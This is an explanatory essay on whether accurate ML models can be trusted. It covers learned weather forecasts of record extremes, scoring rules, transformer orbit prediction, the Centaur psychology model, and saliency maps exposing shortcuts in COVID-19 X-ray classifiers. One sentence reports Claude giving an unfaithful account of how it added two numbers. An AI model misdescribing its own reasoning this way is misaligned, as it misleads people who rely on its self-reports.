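Now a researcher keeps only the days that broke the old record of 39°C. About 400 remain, averaging 41°C, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. If the researcher keeps only the days above 41°C, all of them reached 42°C and the forecast looks 4 degrees too low. It looks worse because the researcher has thrown away the days on which it was too high. The forecast itself hasn't changed, and nobody could have improved it.

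Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond the record* that this happens with any ideal forecast of the average. As long as the information behind the forecast stays the same, raising the cut-off never shrinks the shortfall. A perfect model of this type would therefore show an error that grows with the size of the record.

HRES also gives one number for each place and time, but it is a single physical run and doesn't average over the possibilities. Suppose the old record is 41°C, and over 100 days the temperature reaches 42°C on ten days and 36°C on the other 90. A physics run predicts 42°C on ten days and is right on six. It predicts 36°C on the other 90 days, so it misses four of the ten records.

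A network trained on squared error and given the same information would forecast the average temperature for each situation. On the ten days when the run predicts 42°C, the network would forecast 0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × 36 = 39.6°C. On the other 90 days, it would forecast about 36.3°C.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error, all days | Root mean squared error, record days | Records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
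| Single physics run | 1.70°C | 3.79°C | 10 |
| Average with the same information | 1.50°C | 4.07°C | 0 |

The network's forecast is better overall, looks worse on record days and never includes a record. Zhang and colleagues reported a similar pattern. Yet the network in this example isn't missing any information about records. If it gave probabilities, it would give a 60% chance of a record on each of the ten days. The example fits GraphCast best, because a network trained on absolute error would forecast the median, which here equals the physics run's forecast.

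Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same effect between two physics-based forecasts. On days with record heat, HRES had a much lower error than the average of the European ensemble. Such a gap can therefore arise without any failure to extrapolate, but this example can't show how much of the gap Zhang and colleagues measured arose this way.

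Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to remove the difference by converting each single forecast into probabilities in the same way. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the converted learned forecasts often held more information about extremes than HRES did. But the conversion was optimized on the test data, so a forecaster could not count on doing as well with future records.

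### How to score forecasts of rare events

Even when forecasts are probabilities, scoring only the days with records would reward exaggerating the chance of a record. Suppose records are set on 10 of 100 similar days. One forecaster gives a 10% chance every day, and another gives 100%. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if a record is set, 0 if not), so lower is better.

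Suppose records occur on ten of 100 days. An honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of a record every day, while an alarmist gives 100%. Forecasts are scored by squared error, so lower is better. On the ten record days, the honest forecaster scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the alarmist scores a perfect 0. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster averages 0.09 and the alarmist 0.90. Researchers therefore need to score every day and fix the threshold for a record beforehand.

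The Brier score doesn't measure how far a record is broken, so both groups also used a version of the *continuous ranked probability score*, which measures in degrees how far the whole range of forecast outcomes lies from what happened. Before calculating it, they raised every temperature below the old record to the record, in both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the record is 40°C, forecasts of 25°C and 30°C then score the same, while a false alarm at 43°C still worsens the score. For cold records they did the reverse.

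### Learned ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested two newer learned models that produce their own ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on temperatures over land in 2022. They defined a record as a temperature above the highest in ERA5 for the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. Forecasts ran from 12 hours to five days ahead.

Between 39% and 45% of the heat records exceeded every member of the European physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. The learned ensembles were slightly larger, with 64 and 56 members against 50, so they were a little more likely to include an extreme value, but that can't explain most of the gap.

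They didn't achieve this by predicting records too often. Records happened almost exactly as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but about 1.5 times as often as the raw physics ensemble predicted. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, all the models gave similar forecasts for London on 19 July four and a half days ahead. By 36 hours ahead, the members of the physics ensemble had clustered below the temperature London reached, while the learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave that temperature a substantial probability.

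Weather services, however, rarely publish raw model output. They first correct it statistically, for instance by raising the forecasts for a valley where the model is usually too cold. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard correction to the physics ensemble, the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast fell to between 9% and 16%, as good as WeatherNext 2. Many of the missed records therefore came from known local biases and too narrow a spread, not from a deep fault in the physics. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14%.

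### Cold, wind and larger records

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, against the European one, on a coarser grid and up to ten days ahead. They scored the forecasts on records and then on progressively larger ones. To compare places with steady and changeable climates, they measured the size of a record as

depth = (new value − old record)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of that month's highest value from year to year. If July's highest temperature typically varies by 1.5 degrees in some town, then beating the old record by 3 degrees gives a depth of 2. For cold records the sign is reversed.

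Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. Ten days ahead, they scored only 2% to 10% better on heat and 9% to 17% better on cold. For wind, three of the learned ensembles scored 16% to 19% better at two days, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse. At ten days, two of the three better ensembles scored slightly worse than the physics ensemble on the deepest records.

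For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage grew with depth. At a depth of 2 or more, their scores two days ahead were 55% to 62% better than the physics ensemble's. This suggests that they can extrapolate, but the evidence is only 28 readings from grid cells, and neighbouring cells may have recorded the same heatwave. The learned ensembles also gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms, because the physics ensemble forecast such large records about eight times as often as they occurred. On the 28 readings themselves, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 18% worse than the physics ensemble's.

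Forecasting a low chance of a record on the many days when none occurs helps a city decide whether to open cooling centres, but it is different from forecasting a record heatwave well when one comes. The evidence on this point is better for cold. On the 203 readings at a depth of more than 2, WeatherNext 2's error in the record range was about half the physics ensemble's.

### When a change of ground truth changes the winner

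No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction. The usual choices are ERA5 and the HRES starting state, an estimate of the weather when the forecast begins. The starting state comes from a newer version of the physics model with a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres, compared with about 31 for ERA5, so it shows mountains and coasts in more detail.

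ERA5 and the HRES data differ a great deal on extremes. Wessel and colleagues applied the same thresholds to both and counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES. Only 317,268 matched, about half of the ERA5 records and 40% of the HRES ones.

The choice of reference data can reverse a ranking, because each forecast shares the biases of the data behind it. Suppose ERA5 puts a mountain valley at 40°C and the HRES data put it at 38°C. A network trained on ERA5 forecasts 39.8°C, and HRES forecasts 38.3°C. Against ERA5, the network is off by 0.2 degrees and HRES by 1.7. Against the HRES data, the network is off by 1.8 degrees and HRES by 0.3.

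Van Velthoven and colleagues found such a reversal when they retested the kind of models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. They took the 2020 heat and wind records in ERA5 and scored the same two-day forecasts of these events twice. The table gives the root mean squared errors.

| Model | Heat, scored against ERA5 | Heat, scored against HRES data | Wind, scored against ERA5 | Wind, scored against HRES data |
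|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 but first when scored against its own data. This reversal also appeared when the researchers chose days on which both HRES and a learned model had forecast a record, so it doesn't come from selecting days that turned out to be extreme. For wind, HRES ranks first against both datasets.

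The results for learned ensembles also depend on which dataset they are scored against. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen received further training on HRES data. When Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5, most of their advantage over the physics ensemble disappeared, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for record-breaking events three days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the physics ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all against the HRES data.

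Comparing forecasts with thermometer readings only partly avoids this problem, because both reconstructions use those readings. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This supports the learned models, but the margin is smaller than it was with the HRES data. Records also remain hard to forecast. About half of the station records were above the forecasts of every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. A grid cell averages over an area, and a street or valley within it can be much hotter.

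### What each side can still claim

Supporters of learned models can say that the best evidence on record heat now favours their ensembles over the raw physics ensemble. They can also reject the general claim that a network must fail when the weather breaks a historical record. Physics World reports that Zhang and colleagues are now testing learned ensembles.

Supporters of physics-based models can point out that HRES forecast the strength of observed record winds better than the single-forecast learned models did, whichever data the researchers used. They can add that the October studies cover a single year and that the European centre has since increased its ensemble's resolution. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and that it is still unknown whether learned models can forecast unprecedented rainfall or tropical cyclones.

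The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of novelty. A temperature of 40°C was new to London in 2022, but a network trained on data from the whole planet had examples from many other places. Sun and colleagues' network could forecast a strong storm in one ocean if its training data included such storms in another, but not if the data included none. The random forest worked for new people facing familiar gambles but failed when the gambles were unfamiliar. A local record is therefore a weak test of extrapolation, because it may lie well within the range of the model's training data.

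A stronger test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could retrain a learned ensemble without any heatwaves above a chosen severity, then score its probabilities on every day, including days that set no record. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments that remove extremes from training as a complement to their own method. If the models fail, KIT lists adding extremes simulated by physics models to the training data as a possible remedy. This could give a network examples of heatwaves that have never been recorded, but those examples would be only as accurate as the physics models that produced them.

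## Does accurate prediction show that the model has found the mechanism?

A model is more likely to keep working in new conditions if it has learned the mechanism behind its data, and people often take accurate predictions as a sign that it has. Researchers can best check whether a model has learned the mechanism when they already know it themselves, as they do for planets and, to a large extent, for the atmosphere. This is harder to check for human choices because researchers don't know the mechanism behind them.

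### A network that predicted orbits

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves around the sun in an ellipse. His rule predicted the planets' positions very well, but it couldn't explain why orbits have that shape, and it was no help with other problems. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains tides and falling apples.

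Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. In solar systems not used in training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

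This held-out test couldn't show whether the network had learned a rule like Kepler's or one like Newton's, because either would pass. Vafa and colleagues therefore studied the network's *inductive bias*, meaning the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when many rules fit a few examples. Someone who knows Newton's law and sees the forces on a few planets will use masses and distances to work out the forces on the others. A network that had learned the law should do much the same.

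### The inductive bias probe

In one of their simpler examples, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move right, move left or stay. A network is given only the list of moves and learns to predict the next one. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the counter on square 2, so a network that tracks the counter's position should treat them alike. The probe has five steps.

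1. The researchers specify the mechanism they are looking for and the hidden state it assigns to each input. Here the state is the counter's square.
2. They invent a task whose answers depend only on the state. For example, they might randomly label squares 2 and 5 with a 1 and the others with a 0.
3. They fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further, on a few lists of moves with these labels. They then record its answers for other lists.
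4. They repeat this with many random labellings.
5. They measure how consistently the network gives the same answer to lists that end on the same square, and how well its answers distinguish lists that end on different squares.

A network that always gave the same answer would score perfectly on consistency, so the researchers also measure how well a network tells squares apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for telling squares apart, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

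For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 invented tasks that depended on this state and compared its answers with those of a model that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

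They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the formula made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. For the model that received the true state, the program found Newton's law every time.

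The network probably doesn't follow the strange formulas, since a program that searches for short formulas returns one even when none fits well. But the formulas do show that the network's answers didn't follow one simple law.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn enough about a system to do the task they were trained for. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained to predict legal moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one. Across several types of network, those that scored better on the probe also did better at new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

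### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. They made three changes to that setup.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins, and each bin began with its own random code, so the codes initially held no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Even after training, the codes only roughly matched the bins' true positions, which made it hard to compute the distances that Newton's law requires. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

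When the network used its own predictions as inputs, small errors built up until the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs.

With these two changes, the network predicted orbits better than versions that used bins, but it had learned something resembling Kepler's rule. The researchers could calculate the length and width of each ellipse from the network's internal activity with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), and the force less accurately, with an R² of about 0.9.

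Their last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. By Newton's laws, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Suppose a planet is circling the sun at a distance of 1, in units where its acceleration due to gravity is also 1. One time step of 0.2 ago, it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199) in the next step. Gravity pulls it 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle.

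Two points aren't enough to determine an ellipse by geometry alone, so the network could no longer predict by fitting a curve. The R² for the force rose to 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse's measurements fell to about 0.9. But the Newtonian network predicted less accurately than the Keplerian one. An error in one point affects a calculation from two points more than it affects a curve fitted to many.

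Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, which built in a small piece of theory. They also used a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finding the force in a network's internal activity also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had designed their probe to avoid that weakness by testing how the network behaves on new tasks.

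Liu and colleagues suggest that a network needs the mechanism to make reliable predictions in radically new situations, though they didn't test this. Suppose a spacecraft fires its engine halfway through the recorded journey. An ellipse fitted to the whole journey would be wrong, but a rule based on the last two positions would work again almost as soon as the engine stopped.

### Weather forecasts that run backwards

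Learned weather models can also be better at forecasting than at capturing the physics. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such models in reverse, to predict yesterday's weather from today's. They counted a prediction as useful while its departures from normal conditions correlated above 0.6 with the real ones. On the ERA5 data, the ordinary version was useful up to 9.1 days ahead and the reversed version up to 6.5 days back.

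Based on the physics, the reversed version should hardly work. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the air, so a calculation that runs backwards has to magnify them. If mixing halves a small ripple in temperature every hour, the reversed calculation must double it every hour. An error of 0.01 degrees would then grow to more than 10 degrees in ten hours. When researchers run physics equations of this kind backwards, the errors quickly overwhelm the result.

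The learned models also lacked the butterfly effect in its strict sense, which involves more than sensitivity to small changes. In a simple chaotic system, errors grow at a steady rate. If they double every day, a forecaster who makes the starting error 1,000 times smaller gains about ten days. In the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster at first, because they begin in small, fast movements of air and then spread to larger ones. Each improvement in the starting data therefore gains less time than the one before, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. The physics models in the study showed this pattern, but the learned models did not, whether run forwards or backwards.

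### Why coarser data gave better forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute these results to coarse training data, which omit small air movements and include the weather only every few hours. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that mimics the atmosphere with 8 slow variables for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks with the same design, varying the direction of prediction, the variables in the data and the time between observations.

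Like the learned weather models, the networks that were given only the slow variables, at the longest intervals, forecast well, could predict the past and lacked the butterfly effect. The networks that were given every variable at every step matched the behavior of the equations much more closely. Small errors grew rapidly, and predictions of the past broke down. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

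On this account, a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small movements on the large ones. Because it doesn't track each small movement, it avoids the errors that grow quickly at that scale.

The researchers found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each network on its own. The 24-hour network produced useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. The 1-hour network produced useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, but its errors grew quickly and spread from small scales to large ones, much as they do in a physics model.

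The hourly network runs 24 times to cover a day, so its own errors have more chances to build up, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, a sign of unphysical behavior. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it has the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz experiments are cleaner evidence for their explanation because the researchers controlled exactly what was missing from the data in those experiments.

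Whether the missing physics is a fault depends on the use. It seems to be an advantage when forecasting next week's weather. But a meteorologist who used such a model to estimate how much further ahead we could forecast with better satellites would probably get too optimistic an answer. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are most concerned about climate projections, where the missing processes may matter more. Physicists also leave out sound waves from many weather programs, since they take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather, but small movements of air matter far more.

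### A language model trained on psychology experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to build a single model that could predict behavior in many kinds of psychology experiment. They converted the records of 160 experiments, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, into text. They then fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on this text to predict what each person did next, and called the result Centaur.

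The model's score is the average of −ln(probability), using the probability it gave to each choice a person actually made, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
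| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None tested |

In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialised models, which were mostly psychological theories of particular tasks, including prospect theory. Random guessing among three options would score 1.10, so the theory fitted to the two-option task did little better than guessing. Andrews and colleagues found the reverse with lotteries, where the theories did better on unfamiliar gambles. However, their random forest learned from one group's answers at a time, while Centaur started with a language model's general knowledge and then learned from many experiments.

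The comparison also favoured Centaur because it read each person's earlier choices and could adapt to that person, whereas each theory used one set of parameter values for everybody. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit theory-driven models to each person separately.

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and say that researchers still have to translate the model into such a theory.

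### Prediction without a theory of the mind

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, doubt that Centaur is a step toward a theory of the mind. They argue that such a theory consists of mechanisms, and Centaur offers none. A serious theory of memory, for example, rules out memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think a model like Centaur could learn to reproduce even that pattern if it appeared in the data. If so, we can learn little about how memory works from the model's success with real people. Fudenberg and colleagues' finding that neural networks can fit almost any artificial subject supports this objection.

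Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur had become specialized in predicting people. In a set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of an artificial player's. This shows that the trained model doesn't predict everything equally well, but it doesn't rule out that the same method could have learned some quite different behavior.

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, welcome the collection of experiments as a resource but dispute the claims about theory. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's in their tests. O'Grady (2025) reports that critics pointed to its recall of too many digits and its superhuman reaction times.

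Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like results. They gave five other language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks, without training them on the psychology data. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the models' probabilities from repeated answers. But if such different models fit the same choices, a good fit can't show which, if any, works like a person.

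Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still predicted better than the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions, and also when they replaced them with an order always to choose the letter J. When they removed everything except the letters people had chosen, it still did better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues in the records and doesn't truly understand the tasks.

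The results with missing or false instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the records still described what people saw, chose and won, which often reveals the task. A good predictor would also ignore an instruction that the people in the record were clearly not following. The test with letters alone is stronger evidence, because it removed all information about the task. It suggests that habits such as repeating or alternating choices explain some of Centaur's success, and that the specialised models missed some of these habits. However, Centaur did best with the full original text, so it was also using information about the task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's developers did not answer its questions about the study before publication.

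### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole sequence

Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could produce realistic behavior without being given a person's earlier choices. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options. Option 1 gives a reward 80% of the time and option 2 gives one 20% of the time, and these odds switch after 50 rounds.

Suppose someone chooses option 1 for 55 rounds, notices the change and chooses option 2 for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if we use the rule to play the game, starting with option 1, it will choose option 1 in every round. The rule predicts this person's choices well without any of the learning that the task is designed to measure.

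Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. It predicted the next choice better than the original Llama model, but it adapted less well to the switch when it played by itself, and in some runs it never adapted. The comparison data for this task came from a standard learning theory, not from people. The researchers did use human data for a card-sorting task that was absent from Centaur's training. A specialised model predicted choices in that task better than Centaur and produced more realistic ones.

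On another task, the two groups of researchers disagree. People explore uncertain options more when they have more choices left, since they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored about as much as people when it played alone, and earned about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't explore uncertain options more when it had more choices left. The two groups used different measures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

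### Using a black box to find a theory

Even if Centaur contains no theory, it can help researchers build one. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. They turned this rule into a formal model and compared it with Centaur on a measure that rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better.

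They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies: counting the positive ratings and favouring reliable experts. The new model scored 71.7 and was still simple enough to read.

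This is close to Breiman's advice to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand. Centaur's accuracy showed that the choices were more predictable than the first rule implied, but researchers had to find the pattern and turn it into a theory. They appear to have scored the new model on the same choices that suggested the revision, so the new model still needs a test on new people.

### When the missing mechanism matters for trust

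People have little reason to give up accuracy for a more faithful mechanism when they use a model for the task it was tested on and conditions stay much the same. An astronomer who only wants to know where to point a telescope would lose accuracy by switching from the Keplerian network to the Newtonian one. A farmer planning next week's harvest should likewise prefer the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather to the hourly one.

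A model that predicts accurately can fail when it is used to answer a different question, even if nothing about the world has changed. The transformer predicted the planets' positions well but could not predict the forces on them. Centaur predicted players' next choices, but when it played alone, it did not always learn from its rewards as the players had. Accuracy on one question is weak evidence of accuracy on another, unless the model has learned something that connects them. Newton's law connects positions with forces, so a physicist who trusts it for one has reason to trust it for the other.

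Researchers can sometimes test the new question directly. Namazova and colleagues accept that a black box that produced realistic behavior could be a good substitute for human participants in planning experiments, even if it didn't explain how people think. They compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A reliabilist could therefore accept all three cases and ask only for a separate test for each use.

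But such tests require researchers to know the right answers already. Vafa and colleagues could check the transformer's forces against Newton's law, and they could design their probe because they knew which state to look for. Psychologists have no agreed account of the mind to check a model against, and doctors often have none for a disease. They can still rule out a proposed mechanism by finding behavior that it can't produce, as Centaur's critics tried to do with memory and reaction times. To support a mechanism, they need tests that a model would probably fail if it worked differently from people. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post about earlier work by Bowers and colleagues, calls this severe testing.

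## Do explanations reveal faults that tests miss?

Severe tests of a model's mechanism take time and specialist knowledge. Many people who want to know how a black box reached an answer use a post-hoc explanation instead, because software can produce one for almost any model. Supporters hope these explanations will reveal shortcuts and other faults that a high held-out score can hide. Critics suspect the explanations mainly make people more comfortable with models they still don't understand.

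### Two ways to explain a prediction

LIME describes how a black box behaves around a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

Suppose a network gives a patient with a temperature of 39°C a 60% chance of pneumonia, and across the altered copies the chance rises by about 5 points per degree, so LIME's slope for temperature is 5. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) multiply such a slope by the difference between the patient's value and the average to get a contribution. If the average temperature is 37°C, the contribution is 5 × (39 − 37) = 10 points. The slope applies only to patients much like this one, and at 41°C the predicted chance might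 rise faster or level off.

SHAP, the method Carriero and colleagues used on their kidney model, relies on *Shapley values*, which come from a rule for dividing the gains of teamwork fairly. Suppose another model predicts the risk of pneumonia from two inputs.

| | Normal oxygen | Low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | 10% | 30% |
| Fever | 20% | 60% |

A patient with both fever and low oxygen has a risk of 60%, 50 points higher than that of a patient with neither. To divide the 50 points, we add the signs one at a time. If fever comes first, it adds 10 points and low oxygen then adds 40. If low oxygen comes first, it adds 20 and fever then adds 30. Each sign's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, which is 20 points for fever and 30 for low oxygen. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order, and it usually compares the patient with many people in the data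 instead of one healthy person.

Shapley values are easy to misread. Fever's Shapley value for this patient is 20 points, but without the fever, the model's predicted risk would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model does, and *plausible* if it fits what the reader expects. Claude's claim that it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method was plausible but not faithful. The SHAP result for the kidney model, in which older age lowered the predicted risk, was faithful but implausible to anyone who knew the disease. People looking for faults need explanations that are faithful even when they are implausible, because a network that relies on a shortcut is doing something a doctor wouldn't expect.

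Explanations can also be faithful to different degrees. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a readable model that must agree with the black box on every case observed so far, and revising it whenever the two disagree. The paper doesn't claim that the readable model follows the black box's hidden reasoning. An auditor could use the readable model to summarise past decisions, but couldn't use it to rule out a fault, because of the separation theorem.

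### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. They combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, all labelled negative. As with Wu and Zhang's photographs of faces, the source of an image revealed its label. Janizek told the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington that a network can learn from such data to tell the datasets apart without learning anything about the disease.

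DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUC, which measures how well a network ranks positive cases above negative ones, was above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the training dataset. On the other dataset, the average AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76. The networks had therefore lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Simpler models had the same problem.

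The outside test showed that something was wrong but not what. To find out, the researchers made *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by its influence on the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left and right sides of an X-ray, arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. They then trained another network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones. This network made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the letters and the borders.

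Finally, they tested these suspicions by editing the images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the left-right markers between the positive and the negative image. The negative patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. The positive patient's fell only slightly, from over 99.9% to about 98.7%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four changed the output more than swapping the markers did. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

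This fault did not show in the held-out score, but it did show in the outside test, before anyone made a saliency map. The maps helped the researchers work out which cues to test. DeGrave and colleagues also argue that an outside test can miss a shortcut. In both of their datasets, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images, so a network that relied on position would keep part of its score in the outside test. Networks could also identify a patient's sex almost perfectly in the dataset they had not trained on. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could gain accuracy just by recognising men.

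Other teams found similar signs. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a clinical review of 500 saliency maps, which often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lungs typical of the disease. The maps in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* highlighted the lungs, but also tubes, wires and written annotations. A highlighted tube is a reason to investigate further by editing the tube out of the image and running the network again.

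Some shortcuts affect the entire image, so an explanation map has no particular region to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains separate networks to detect differences in the contrast and sharpness of whole images.

### Why critics distrust explanations

In a 2021 article in Science, Babic and colleagues warned doctors against relying on post-hoc explanations of a model's predictions, because these are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions" (quoted in the Error Statistics blog post *The AI/ML Wars*). They called the apparent benefit of such explanations "fool's gold" and wanted regulators to put more weight on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices.

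A second method used to explain a model can reproduce the model's answer without following the steps that led to it. This objection to explanations has less force once somebody has tested the explanation. Swapping the left-right markers showed that the markers affected DeGrave and colleagues' network, regardless of how the researchers came to suspect them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more exact limit for methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common way to make saliency maps.

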